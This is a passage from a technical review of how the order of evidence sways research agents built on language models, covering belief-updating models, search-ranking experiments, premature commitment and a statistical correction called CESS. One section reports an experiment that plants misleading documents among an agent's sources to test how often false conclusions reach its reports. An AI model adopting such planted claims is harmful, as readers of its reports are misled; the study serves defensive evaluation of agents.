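6. Report accuracy on average and in the worst order.

Running each of 150 questions six times gives 900 results, but runs of the same question are not independent. If they nearly always agree, treating them as independent makes the confidence interval for accuracy about 2.4 times too narrow. To avoid this, the tester draws 150 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each question drawn, and recalculates accuracy. After thousands of repetitions (Ren and colleagues use 10,000), the middle 95% of these accuracy values form the confidence interval.

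McNemar's test is suitable if the tester expects verdicts to change in a particular direction. It uses only the questions on which the verdict changed. Suppose moving study E to the front turns 14 favourable verdicts unfavourable and 3 unfavourable ones favourable. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The test would miss an order effect that changed equal numbers of verdicts in each direction, so it can't replace the same-order control. Xiao and Yu use it with a correction for testing many models. Without a correction, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

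Failing to detect a change does not show that the conclusion is stable, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Xiao and Yu accept two conditions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±5 percentage points. In a test of whether a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy, the interval for Claude Sonnet 5 ran from −5.05 to +1.00. They did not count this as equivalence, because the interval extended 0.05 points past the limit they had set in advance.

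Missing answers can undermine the comparison too. Claude Fable 5 gave no usable answer on 40 of 200 questions with the search results in one order and on 34 with them in the other. On the 135 questions it answered in both orders, it chose the wrong answer 9.6 percentage points more often when the document supporting that answer came first. The difference over all 200 questions could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

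Testers often need a larger sample than they expect. In FACET-PROBE, the interval was about ±8 percentage points with 150 questions and between ±12 and ±15 with 50. Halving an interval takes about four times as many questions, so ±4 would require about 600. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues with the same pattern. On 500 programming tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement in an agent's success rate takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Extra runs of the same questions reduce chance variation but don't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

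The worst-order result also needs a control. An agent that answers correctly 95% of the time in every order will get all six runs right on only 74% of questions. If the tester scores each question by its worst run, accuracy appears to fall by 21 points even though order has no effect. The fair comparison is with the worst of six runs in the same order.

With few documents, a tester can try every order. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all 120 orders of five documents and sorted questions by whether the model was right in all orders, some or none. A flip rate groups the questions the model always answers correctly with those on which it always gives the same wrong answer, because the answer never changes in either case.

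Real systems can also be stable without being accurate. On Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, which ranks agents by how well they cope with faults and changes in their input, the top agent scores 0.98 for robustness but answers only 37.8% of questions correctly. Another scores 0.95 and answers 74.7% correctly. Xiao and colleagues give an even clearer example, using questions from medical reviews. Guessing the same value every time was unaffected by order and had an average error of 0.273 on their scale from −1 to +1. Averaging the documents that an agent had read was very sensitive to order, but its error was lower, at 0.174 on average and 0.252 in the less favourable order.

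## Changing the order in which an agent meets evidence during a search

When an agent runs its own search, the order of the results affects which documents it reads, so order can change the conclusion even if the agent weighs every study correctly. Suppose an agent adds up the scores of the six studies as it reads them and stops once the total reaches +1.5 or −1.5. If it reads A first, the total is +1.6, so it stops after one study and reports a probability of 0.83 that the treatment works. If it reads E, D and F first, the total falls to −1.6, so it stops after three studies and reports 0.17. If it had read all six studies, it would have reported 0.77 in either order.

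Both reports give the right probability for what the agent had read. With random orders, this agent would rarely reach the wrong verdict. The total reaches −1.5 only if D, E and F all come first, which happens in 36 of the 720 orders. But a search engine that ranks those three at the top would cause the error every time.

The order of evidence can influence an agent's conclusion by changing which documents the agent reads and how it weighs them. These two effects can work in opposite directions, because stopping a search early favours the first documents, while some ways of combining evidence favour the last.

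### Hogarth and Einhorn's model of belief adjustment

Psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential model in 1992 of how people combine evidence that arrives in sequence. A person starts with some degree of belief in a claim and adjusts it after each item. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the rule as

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(eₖ) − R)

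Here Cₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1; s(eₖ) is the strength of that item; R is a reference point; and wₖ is a weight between 0 and 1.

To model judgments of whether a single claim is true, Hogarth and Einhorn set R to 0 and let the strength of evidence run from −1 to +1. The weight is 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for favourable evidence and Cₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence, so an item with a strength of +0.5 moves the belief halfway to 1, and an item with a strength of −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. A strong belief therefore loses more from unfavourable evidence and gains less from favourable evidence than a weak one does. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

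Suppose someone's belief starts at 0.5 and they receive one favourable item and one unfavourable item. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The last item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. When the first item has more influence, they call it a primacy effect.

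The formula also gives the size of the recency effect. If the favourable item has strength p and the unfavourable one has strength −n, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by p × n, whatever the starting belief. If all the evidence is favourable, order makes no difference, because an item of strength s multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by 1 − s, and the product is the same in any order. The model therefore predicts order effects only when evidence conflicts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments in which people showed recency effects for conflicting evidence, and larger ones when the items were further apart. Training the participants did not remove these effects.

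Hogarth and Einhorn's model distinguishes judging after each item from judging only at the end. It predicts recency when people judge after each item. When people judge only at the end, it predicts primacy in short, simple tasks but recency in complex ones, where people have trouble remembering everything and instead adjust their judgment as they go.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested this prediction with 159 people who read a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Those who judged only after each complete set of four showed no significant order effect, although the task was complex. With 78 people in this group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

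People who judged step by step roughly followed Bayes' rule, given their own estimates of how probable each item was if the defendant was guilty or innocent. If those estimates had stayed the same regardless of order, Bayes' rule would have produced no order effect. The order may therefore have changed how strong the same evidence seemed to them.

Some order effects reflect a reasonable inference about why an item came first. In an experiment by Barnett and colleagues, a contestant could choose which stick to show participants to convince them that a set of sticks was longer than five inches on average. Participants who expected the contestant to show the longest stick took a six-inch stick as evidence that the average was below five inches. Similarly, an agent that expects a search engine to put the best evidence first could take a first result that only weakly supports a claim as evidence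 against it.

### Language models that update step by step

An agent that revises its notes after every document resembles a person judging step by step. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models revised a patient's estimated risk as new findings arrived, and signs that the patient was getting worse changed the estimates more than equally strong signs of improvement. The gap was 4.8 percentage points for subtle findings, 12.1 for moderate ones and 19.7 for strong ones.

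A low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, and the weight in Hogarth and Einhorn's formula accounts for this. Adjusting for it explained part of the gap for subtle findings, but the gap for moderate and strong findings remained. An uneven response causes an order effect only when the weight of a finding depends on what came before it. If a model counted every worsening finding twice, for example, the total would be the same in any order.

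*Elicitation Matters* provides more direct evidence of this dependence. The models received measurements of an unknown function one at a time. Each measurement could only rule out possible functions, yet the models' confidence first fell and then recovered. Confidence reached its low point earlier when the most informative measurements came first. When the researchers inserted one contradictory measurement, the models recovered least if it came late, because fewer supporting measurements remained. The models answered without written reasoning, so an agent that reasons between steps might behave differently.

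*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a child's visits to several medical specialists, all played by language models that wrote in a shared medical record. The study tried six orders of the specialists and asked the simulated pediatrician how plausible it was that an infection had caused the child's symptoms. The answer varied with the order, and the rheumatologist, who was open to this explanation, had the most influence when seen early. In related tests, early notes in the record kept influencing later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes weakened the effect.

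This experiment combines both effects of order, because specialists can request laboratory tests and an early visit can therefore add results that a later specialist reads. The simulation also covers only one case, with three runs for each order.

### Swapping two search results

Xiao and Yu isolated the order of search results more carefully. They gave ten models questions about fictional facts, such as who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Each pool contained three documents that supported the correct answer, two that supported a particular wrong answer, and unrelated documents.

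The agent could make three tool calls, for example to search once and open two documents. The first page of results listed one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the correct answer and one neutral document. In one version, the document supporting the wrong answer came before the one supporting the correct answer, and in the other they swapped places. Nothing else on the page or in the rest of the pool changed. Each model received 200 questions in both versions.

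The table shows how much more often each model chose the wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The full-evidence column shows the same difference when the agent received all five relevant documents at once instead of searching. The last column shows how often the searching agent declined to choose an answer, averaged over both orders.

| Model | Effect during search (percentage points) | 95% interval | Effect with full evidence | No choice during search |
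|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | 58.1 to 72.4 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 37.7 to 52.3 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | 27.0 to 41.7 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | 26.2 to 39.7 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 19.8 to 32.5 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | 15.1 to 27.8 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 11.0 to 22.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 7.2 to 22.6 | 0.0 | 14% |
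| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | Unreliable | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 4.1 to 12.1 | 0.0 | 89% |

Xiao and Yu detected order effects of 7.6 to 66 percentage points during search in nine models. The exception was Fable 5, which failed to answer so many questions that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The largest effect was in MiniMax M2.5, which chose the wrong answer about 69% of the time when the document supporting that answer came first and about 3% of the time when that document came second. Chance is unlikely to explain the nine effects, because random changes of answer should go in both directions about equally often.

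The high rates of no choice are understandable, because an agent that searches once and opens both relevant results has seen one document for each answer. It doesn't know that the pool contains three documents for one answer and two for the other. The experiment therefore largely measures how an agent handles evenly split evidence. In one run that Xiao and Yu reproduce, Haiku 4.5 opened both documents and accurately reported that they conflicted.

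Declining to choose also makes the effect look smaller, because it counts as not choosing the wrong answer. GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table because it so often declined to choose. With the wrong document first, it chose an answer on only 17 of 198 questions, and at least 15 of those answers were wrong.

### What the agents opened

An agent could be wrong because it never opened the document for the correct answer, or it could open that document and still choose the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu's logs help separate these cases. The next table covers only runs in which the document for the wrong answer came first and leaves out Fable 5 because of its missing answers.

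| Model | Runs that opened the correct document | Wrong answers in those runs | Runs that did not open it | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 0% | 142 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 | 12% | 24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190 | 16% | 10 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 165 | 34% | 35 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next | 159 | 22% | 41 | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 192 | 4% | 8 | 100% |
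| GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | 41% | 2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 | 69% | 7 | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 | 66% | 19 | 100% |

Opus 5 usually answered without opening the document that supported the correct answer, and all of its wrong answers came from those runs. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document in 181 of 200 runs but still chose the wrong answer in about two thirds of them. A statistical correction for selective reading might help with errors like Opus 5's, but it would not fix how MiniMax M2.5 weighs documents it has opened.

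Most other models made both kinds of error. Xiao and Yu group Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5 because Sonnet 4.6 was wrong much more often when it had not opened the correct document. But it almost always opened that document, so about 30 of its 40 wrong answers came after it had opened it. Making Sonnet 4.6 open both documents every time would therefore not have prevented most of its errors.

These comparisons don't prove that opening the second document would have prevented Opus 5's errors. The agent chose which documents to open, and it may have opened the second one mainly on questions where it was already in doubt. Opening a document is also an imperfect measure of exposure to its evidence, since the nine-word snippets often revealed which answer a document supported. An audit also found that some answers had been wrongly graded as choosing the wrong candidate. Without these answers, Opus 5's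 error rate when it didn't open the second document falls from 43% to 37%, and its overall order effect falls from 26 to 23 points.

The tight limit on tool calls seems to have increased Opus 5's order effect. In an early version of the experiment, agents could exceed the limit by making several calls at once, and Opus 5's order effect was 7 points. It rose to 36 points when Xiao and Yu began counting every call. MiniMax M2.5's effect hardly changed, at 45 points in the first version and 44 in the second. This fits the opening data, because extra calls help only if the agent would use what it reads. The two versions sometimes showed different documents in the two orders, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the main table.

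### Why full evidence reduced the effect

When the models received all the evidence at the start, the study detected no order effect in nine of the ten, and the results for those nine were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. Only Qwen3-Next still chose the wrong answer more often when a document supporting that answer came first. Xiao and Yu conclude that agents seem more sensitive to initial order when they search than when they receive everything at the start.

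The difference is large, but searching may not explain all of it. With full evidence, the models saw three documents for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, so they could follow the majority. During the search, they typically saw one of each. The full-evidence data also came from earlier runs, in which the models received complete texts instead of snippets and made no tool calls, and the documents after the first were shuffled separately for each version.

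The measure also had little room to show an effect, because most models almost never chose the wrong answer when they had full evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 125 of 200 questions correctly when a document supporting the wrong answer came first, and 141 when a document supporting the correct answer came first. In nearly all other cases, it made no choice. Order may have changed how often Luna chose the correct answer instead of making no choice, which a count of wrong answers would miss. However, the difference of 16 questions could partly be due to chance.

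Supplying all the evidence at once does not generally remove order effects. FACET-PROBE found flip rates of 13% to 72% when evidence passages were shuffled. But deciding early appears to make order effects worse. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, order caused far more disagreement when DeepSeek V4 decided whether to search after two documents than when it waited for all six.

Xiao and Yu's documents were also very short, with a median of 17 or 18 words. A real article may contain dates, methods and reasons that help an agent decide between conflicting claims, but longer documents take up more of the context and may make an agent less likely to open the next one. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger in commercial research agents than in this experiment.

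### How an early lead changes later queries

In the three-call experiment, an early document has little time to influence the search. Xiao and Yu examined longer searches in two other experiments, giving the agent a wrong lead before it began.

In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make eight tool calls, and the pool contained three documents for each candidate answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 43.5 percentage points lower than on the same question without a suggestion. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and its searches returned at least one document for the correct answer in 20.5% of runs, down from 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar pattern.

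Qwen3-Next usually still received documents for the correct answer but opened them in 25.5% of runs, down from 58%. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 received and opened them about as often as before or slightly less often, yet their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 percentage points. Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 had no detected loss of accuracy.

The search tool contributed to Luna's losses. It matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name favoured documents about that person. A search engine that matched meaning might have returned more evidence for the other candidate. A user's suggestion also differs from a document because a model may defer to the user. Still, the experiment shows a plausible way an early document could influence a search, since a name from the document can enter the next query in the same way.

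In the other experiment, Xiao and Yu gave the agent a record of ten earlier search steps that had followed a dead end. The agent then had 12 tool calls to find the productive route. They recorded whether at least one of its searches returned mostly documents on that route. As a control, they used a neutral record of the same length.

In eight of the nine models tested, a record of a dead end reduced switching to the productive route by more than a neutral record did. Qwen3-Next switched in every run without a record, in 87% of runs after a neutral record and in 23.5% after a record of a dead end. Opus 5 switched in every run after a neutral record and in 85% after a dead end, while MiniMax M2.5 always switched. Xiao and Yu detected no difference between describing the earlier work as the agent's own and describing it as someone else's. The effect therefore seems to come from the content of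 the record, and there was no sign that the agents were defending their own earlier work.

### Early evidence and premature commitment

A research agent can also settle on an interim conclusion that guides its later queries and becomes part of its draft. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) calls this premature commitment if the agent accepts or rejects a claim before it has enough evidence. The paper studied it in Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, on two sets of 100 research tasks.

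In one experiment, the agent started with evidence that supported a claim, contradicted it or distracted from it. One measure was how often the agent avoided adopting the position in that evidence until it had found independent support on the web. A second was recall, the share of the expected findings that appeared in the final report. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The recall figures are for one of the task sets.

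| Evidence at the start | Recall of the original agent | Original agent avoided early adoption | Agent with DeepRewind avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Supporting | 14.6% | 43.8% | 72.4% |
| Contradicting | 13.5% | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Distracting | 15.3% | 61.2% | 83.4% |

All three kinds of early evidence, even the supporting kind, lowered recall. One possible reason is that the agent searched more narrowly once it had a position. But the experiment added evidence instead of reordering a fixed set, so it can't show how much of the loss came from timing. Giving the agent the same extra document at the end would be a useful control.

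DeepRewind is a program that checks each interim conclusion before the agent accepts it. A language model estimates how much the conclusion would narrow the alternatives (κ), how much conflicting information it would suppress (λ) and how much work would be needed to undo it (γ), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It also estimates the chance that later research would reveal a contradiction (TC). The program combines these estimates as

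risk = (κ + λ + γ) / 3 × (1 − TC)

and blocks the conclusion if the risk reaches 0.35. Suppose the first three estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5. If the chance of discovering a contradiction is 0.5, the risk is 0.25 and the agent may proceed. If that chance is only 0.2, the risk is 0.40 and the agent has to keep looking. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the program withdraws it along with the parts of the plan and draft that depend on it.

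The agent's starting belief also mattered. When Abaskohi and colleagues had it begin with the most plausible of five competing beliefs, later evidence invalidated 24.0% of the conclusions it accepted along the way, compared with 46.4% when it began with the least plausible. DeepRewind reduced these rates to 8.5% and 20.2%. Across these two conditions and a third with only one starting belief, it reduced premature commitments by 59.1%.

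This measure can miss the worst cases, because it counts a commitment as premature only if the agent later collects evidence against it. An agent that reads one misleading document, accepts its claim and stops will never collect that evidence, so it would score perfectly even though it behaves much like Opus 5 did when it answered without opening the second document. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

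### Evidence that arrives late

In some experiments, late evidence has more influence than early evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading documents to the sources available for 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. Without the misleading documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusions those documents supported.

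The position of the misleading documents in the search results barely affected how often the agents adopted the false conclusion. They adopted it in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it and 64.5% when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than 6 percentage points for any combination of agent and model.

The stage at which the documents arrived mattered much more:

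| When the agent received the misleading evidence | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before research began | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing the report | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Zhu and colleagues' finding on search position seems to conflict with Xiao and Yu's, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Zhu and colleagues' agents received ten results per search and could keep searching, so they still had a good chance of reading a low-ranked document. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls and had to choose between two directly competing documents. Position probably matters more when an agent can read only a few results and those results disagree.

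The greater influence of late evidence fits Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for step-by-step judgment, but a simpler explanation is that an agent has time to find evidence against an early false claim, or may drop it while condensing its notes. A claim that arrives just before writing goes straight into the report. The difference between the two agents supports this explanation. WebThinker, which compresses documents into notes, adopted early false claims less often than DeerFlow, which passes documents on more directly, but this difference disappeared when the claims came late.

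A tester could separate the two explanations by adding the misleading document late and then letting the agent keep searching. If the agent usually abandoned the false conclusion, the main problem would be the lack of time to check it. If it kept the conclusion after reading good evidence against it, the problem would be how it weighs evidence.

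## Estimating what the whole pool supports from the part an agent read

Suppose an agent searches a pool of 30 documents, opens four and finds that they favour a treatment. The whole pool may favour it too, or the search engine may have ranked the favourable documents first. A tester can rerun the search with another ranking to see whether the order affects the agent's conclusion. A statistical method can also estimate the balance of evidence in the whole pool from a single run.

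The simplest estimate is the average over the documents the agent opened. This works well for a random sample, but the agent's sample isn't random, because the documents it reads early influence the rest of its search.

An average can be biased even if nobody favours either side. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good options. In the first half, each option is equally likely to be chosen. In the second half, the option that looks better so far is chosen 90% of the time. The average result for each option then tends to be too low, because an option with a lucky start gets many more observations, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an option with an unlucky start gets few and its average stays low. An agent that drops a line of search after one discouraging document could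 make the same error.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to observations that were unlikely to be included. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to measure a model's error rate when labelling test examples is expensive. Labelling the examples on which the model is least certain overstates the error rate, because those examples tend to be harder. Weights based on the selection probabilities remove this bias.

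### How the correction works

Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to research agents in a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS).

1. Fix the pool. Each document has an evidence score from −1 to +1, whose sign shows which side it supports. The method uses a document's score only if the agent opens it.
2. Define the target as the average score of all the documents in the pool.
3. Before the search, predict every document's score from information already available.
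4. During the search, record the probability of selecting each opened document and the probability of the search lasting that long.
5. Use the prediction errors on the opened documents to correct the average prediction. Errors on documents that the agent was unlikely to open count for more.
6. Keep only part of this correction, because a few documents can make it very unstable.

Steps 3 to 5 give the raw estimate:

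raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × the sum over rounds of (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of documents in the pool |
| K | Maximum number of search rounds, with one document opened per round |
| Yₜ | Score of the document opened in round t |
| mₜ | Predicted score of that document |
| m̄ | Average predicted score of the whole pool |
| pₜ | Probability of selecting that document in round t |
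| sₜ | Probability of the search reaching round t |

Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is correct on average, even if the predictions are poor. A document with a selection probability of 0.1 appears in a tenth of runs, but dividing its error by 0.1 makes it count ten times as much when it appears. Every document in the pool therefore contributes equally on average. Dividing by sₜ makes the same correction for rounds that some runs never reach. The proof requires that the recorded probabilities are correct and that every document has some chance of being selected and every round some chance of being reached.

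### A pool of four documents

In this invented example, the agent opens one document, so K and s₁ are both 1. The pool's average score is +0.10 and the average prediction is +0.20. One ranking puts the supporting documents first and the other puts the opposing documents first, which changes the probability of opening each document.

| Document | Score | Predicted score | Probability, supporting first | Raw estimate if opened | Probability, opposing first | Raw estimate if opened |
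|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.45 | 0.1 | +1.20 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.3 | +0.20 | 0.2 | +0.20 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.30 | 0.4 | −0.18 |

If the agent opens document 1 under the first ranking, the prediction is too low by 0.4. The correction is 0.4 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.25, which gives an estimate of +0.45.

Over many runs, the average score of the opened document is +0.34 when supporting documents come first and −0.14 when opposing documents come first. The raw estimate averages the correct answer, +0.10, under both rankings.

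With longer searches, the estimate must also account for the chance of stopping. Suppose K is 2 and the agent opens document 1 as before. The search then has a 50% chance of continuing. It does continue, and the agent opens document 3, which had a selection probability of 0.25. The second correction is −0.2 / (4 × 0.25 × 0.5) = −0.40. Averaging it with the first gives −0.075, so the raw estimate is +0.125. If the search had stopped after document 1, the estimate would have been +0.325.

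### Why CESS keeps only part of the correction

A single run can be far off. If the agent opens document 4 under the first ranking, the raw estimate is −1.30, which is not even a possible score. The formula for the variance given by Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, shows why. For each item, the prediction adds variance in proportion to

(prediction error)² × (1/probability − 1)

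A prediction error of 0.6 adds six times as much variance when the selection probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.4. Zrnic and Candès limit this variance by choosing the probabilities themselves and sampling more often where they expect the predictions to be wrong. A research agent may do the opposite and rarely open the documents that would contradict its expectations.

CESS therefore shrinks the correction:

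CESS estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

The coefficient λ ranges from 0, which leaves out the documents read, to 1, which keeps the full correction. CESS also limits the estimate to between −1 and +1. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019) explains that shrinking introduces some bias but can reduce the total error by making the estimate less variable.

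In the four-document example with supporting documents first, a λ of 0.5 moves the average estimate from the correct +0.10 to +0.15 but reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.50 to 0.26. The prediction alone would have been off by only 0.10, though a tester could not know this without the scores.

### Results on medical reviews

The main experiment used 200 review questions with 3,169 studies from *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built from the medical literature. Two small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched for four rounds per question under each of three rankings, making 1,200 runs. CESS used a λ of about 0.55, chosen on separate questions.

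In the table, error is the average distance between the estimate and the pool's true average score. Ranking sensitivity is how much the estimate changes when supporting evidence comes first instead of opposing evidence.

| Method | Error | Ranking sensitivity | Error under the worse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every question | 0.273 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.257 |
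| Average of documents read | 0.1743 | 0.2445 | 0.252 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.276 |
| CESS | 0.1583 | 0.1481 | 0.217 |

CESS reduced ranking sensitivity by 39% and error by 9% compared with averaging the documents read. The constant in the top row is the average target on the tuning questions. It is the perfectly stable but inaccurate guess mentioned earlier.

Without shrinkage, the correction did slightly worse than the simple average on all three measures. The correction is right on average, but that is of limited help in a single run with four documents. In a simulation with known probabilities, the same unshrunk correction reduced the gap between two rankings from 0.7478 to 0.0014. That gap was presumably between averages over thousands of runs, where the noise of single runs cancels out.

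Shrinking any estimate towards a fixed value makes it more stable, so Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method in 28 settings. At equal error, CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 settings, with no detected difference in the other 18. But at equal sensitivity, CESS had a larger error in 10 settings and a smaller one in only 3. The experiments don't show that CESS is generally better than simple shrinkage.

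### Results with a public research agent

Xiao and colleagues also tested the method on Open Deep Research, with Qwen2.5-32B as the agent's language model. They kept the agent's planning, queries and report writing but replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed pool and recorded the selection probabilities. The 36 tasks came from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of 907 debatable claims and 8,092 evidence paragraphs introduced in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019). Evidence supporting a claim scored +1, evidence undermining it scored −1, and mixed evidence scored in between.

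Each task had two rankings and three repetitions, for 216 runs. The two runs in each pair began with the same query and used the same random draws. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had issued different queries and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents. The main analysis used only the first two documents in each run.

| Method | Error | Ranking sensitivity | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
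| Average of documents read | 0.573 | 0.5849 | 49% |
| Prediction only | 0.240 | 0 | 33% |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.305 | 0.1492 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.0746 | 31% |

CESS had 60% less error and 87% less ranking sensitivity than the average of the documents read. But the prediction made before the search was enough to produce nearly all of the reduction in error. The last drop in ranking sensitivity, from 0.1492 to 0.0746, also follows directly from setting λ to 0.5, because moving two estimates halfway towards the same fixed value halves the distance between them.

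A longer experiment on the same kind of claims gives better evidence that the recorded selection probabilities matter. In searches of up to ten rounds, Xiao and colleagues recalculated CESS as if every document had been equally likely to be selected, leaving everything else unchanged. Using the recorded probabilities reduced ranking sensitivity from 0.435 to 0.161 but did not make the estimate more accurate. The error was 0.307 without them and 0.310 with them.

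In these longer searches, the constant estimate had a smaller error than CESS (0.279) and pointed in the wrong direction less often (39% compared with 52%). Moving the average of the documents read three quarters of the way towards this constant reduced the error further, to 0.243, but ranking sensitivity was higher than with CESS, at 0.239. CESS probably performed poorly partly because its predictor gave every document on a question the same score. The weighting also discarded a lot of information. Half of the runs contained no more information than about 4.4 equally weighted documents.

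### Why a corrected estimate cannot show the effect of ranking

Xiao and colleagues prove that similar CESS estimates under two rankings don't show that ranking had little effect on the agent. If a method gives the pool's true average under every search policy, meaning every way of ranking, choosing documents and stopping, then the difference between its estimates under two policies must be zero on average, however much the policies changed what the agent read.

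In the four-document pool, reversing the ranking changes what the agent reads, lowering the average score of the opened document by 0.48, from +0.34 to −0.14. The raw estimate corrects for this change, so it averages +0.10 under both rankings.

To measure the effect of a search policy, a tester has to change the policy and compare what the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs on 200 medical questions. Either the agent's selection policy or a uniform random draw chose the documents, and the search ran either for ten rounds or until the agent's stopping rule ended it, after about five rounds on average. They ran each of the four combinations three times per question with each of the two models.

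The selection effect is the average score of the documents read over ten rounds with the agent's selection policy, minus the same average with random selection. The researchers measured how repeatable this effect was with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if differences between questions are consistent across repetitions and near 0 if they are mostly noise. It was 0.68 for OLMo and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect of stopping, measured with random selection, had a correlation of only about 0.10 for both models, which is unsurprising because stopping a random search early mainly makes its average noisier.

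They then checked whether the difference between two CESS estimates could replace the measured selection effect. The rank correlation between that difference and the measured effect was only 0.27 for OLMo and 0.24 for Qwen, and it fell to −0.03 and 0.09 when the researchers held the sequence of queries fixed. A tester measuring how ranking affects an agent should therefore compare the uncorrected results.

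### When some documents can never be reached

The correction cannot account for a document that has no chance of selection, because no number of runs would reveal its score. The tester can still calculate the highest and lowest possible averages for the pool. If ρ is the share of unreachable documents and θ₊ is the average score of the others, the pool's average lies between

(1 − ρ) × θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ) × θ₊ + ρ

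The lower limit assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper limit assumes that every one scores +1. Suppose document 4 in the example is unreachable. The other three average +0.33, so the pool's average must lie between 0 and +0.50. The true value of +0.10 is inside this interval. In practice, the tester also has to estimate θ₊, which adds uncertainty.

The interval is always 2ρ wide, so it quickly becomes uninformative as ρ grows. Xiao and colleagues tested it in a simulation in which the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The intervals contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but their average width was about 1.93 on a scale 2 wide, so almost any value would have fallen inside them.

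Further assumptions can narrow the interval. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) assume a limit on how quickly expected outcomes can change as cases become less alike. In the example, a tester might assume that documents 3 and 4 are similar enough for their scores to differ by at most 0.5. Document 4 would then score between −0.7 and +0.3, and the pool's average would lie between about +0.08 and +0.33. The assumption could easily fail for research evidence, since two trials with nearly identical descriptions can have opposite results. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit to see how much the answer depends on it.

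### Limits of the method

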